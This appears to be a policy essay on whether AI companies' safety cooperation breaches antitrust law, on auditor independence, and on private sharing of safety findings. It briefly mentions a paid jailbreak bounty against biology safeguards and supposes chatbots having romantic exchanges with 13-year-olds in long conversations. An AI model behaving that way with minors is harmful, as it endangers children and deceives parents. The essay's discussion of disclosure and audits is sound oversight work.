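Competitors who meet to discuss safety can get into trouble with competition law. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on AI safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said they had been cooperating for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). In August, Axios reported that the leading companies had also signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

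On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one.

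The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of test results, which is much easier to defend. If one company tells another, "Your chatbot probably fails this conversation too," both can improve their products and still compete. If they agree that neither will launch a teen chatbot before June, customers have fewer products to choose from, whatever the motive. American antitrust agencies took a similar view of computer security in 2014, when they said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies that exchange test results should still not discuss prices or launch dates.

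Cooperation on safety can also delay improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to avoid competing over them, including by agreeing that none would install new equipment before the others were ready. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could similarly agree on an easy self-harm test and treat a pass as good enough.

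Publishing the tests and results would reduce this danger, because outsiders could see whether the standard was too low. A formal exemption from antitrust law would do less to protect the public. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

### Who pays, and who can read the results

Companies usually choose and pay the outsiders who test their products, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about evaluators' independence and the science they rely on. On 29 September 2026, six US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by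 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this arrangement for some of the 473 factories they studied. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the economists made several changes at once, it is unclear how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Pollution is also easier to measure than how well a chatbot treats people. Still, AI companies could pay into a common fund and let somebody else pick the testers,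 which would also settle who pays for shared tests.

Some agreements let companies share findings only with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their most advanced models, mainly concerning weapons and cyberattacks. Later that year, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that got around its biology safeguards. It made participants sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings, which is sensible for work related to bioweapons.

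A similar arrangement for children's safety would be harder to justify. By early 2027, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the body ever covers children's safety, its members could learn that all their chatbots have romantic exchanges with 13-year-olds in long conversations, and agree to fix this quietly while parents, unaware of the problem, keep allowing the chatbots. The body could instead warn its members on the day someone finds a flaw, give them 90 days to fix it, and then publish which products had it and which still do.
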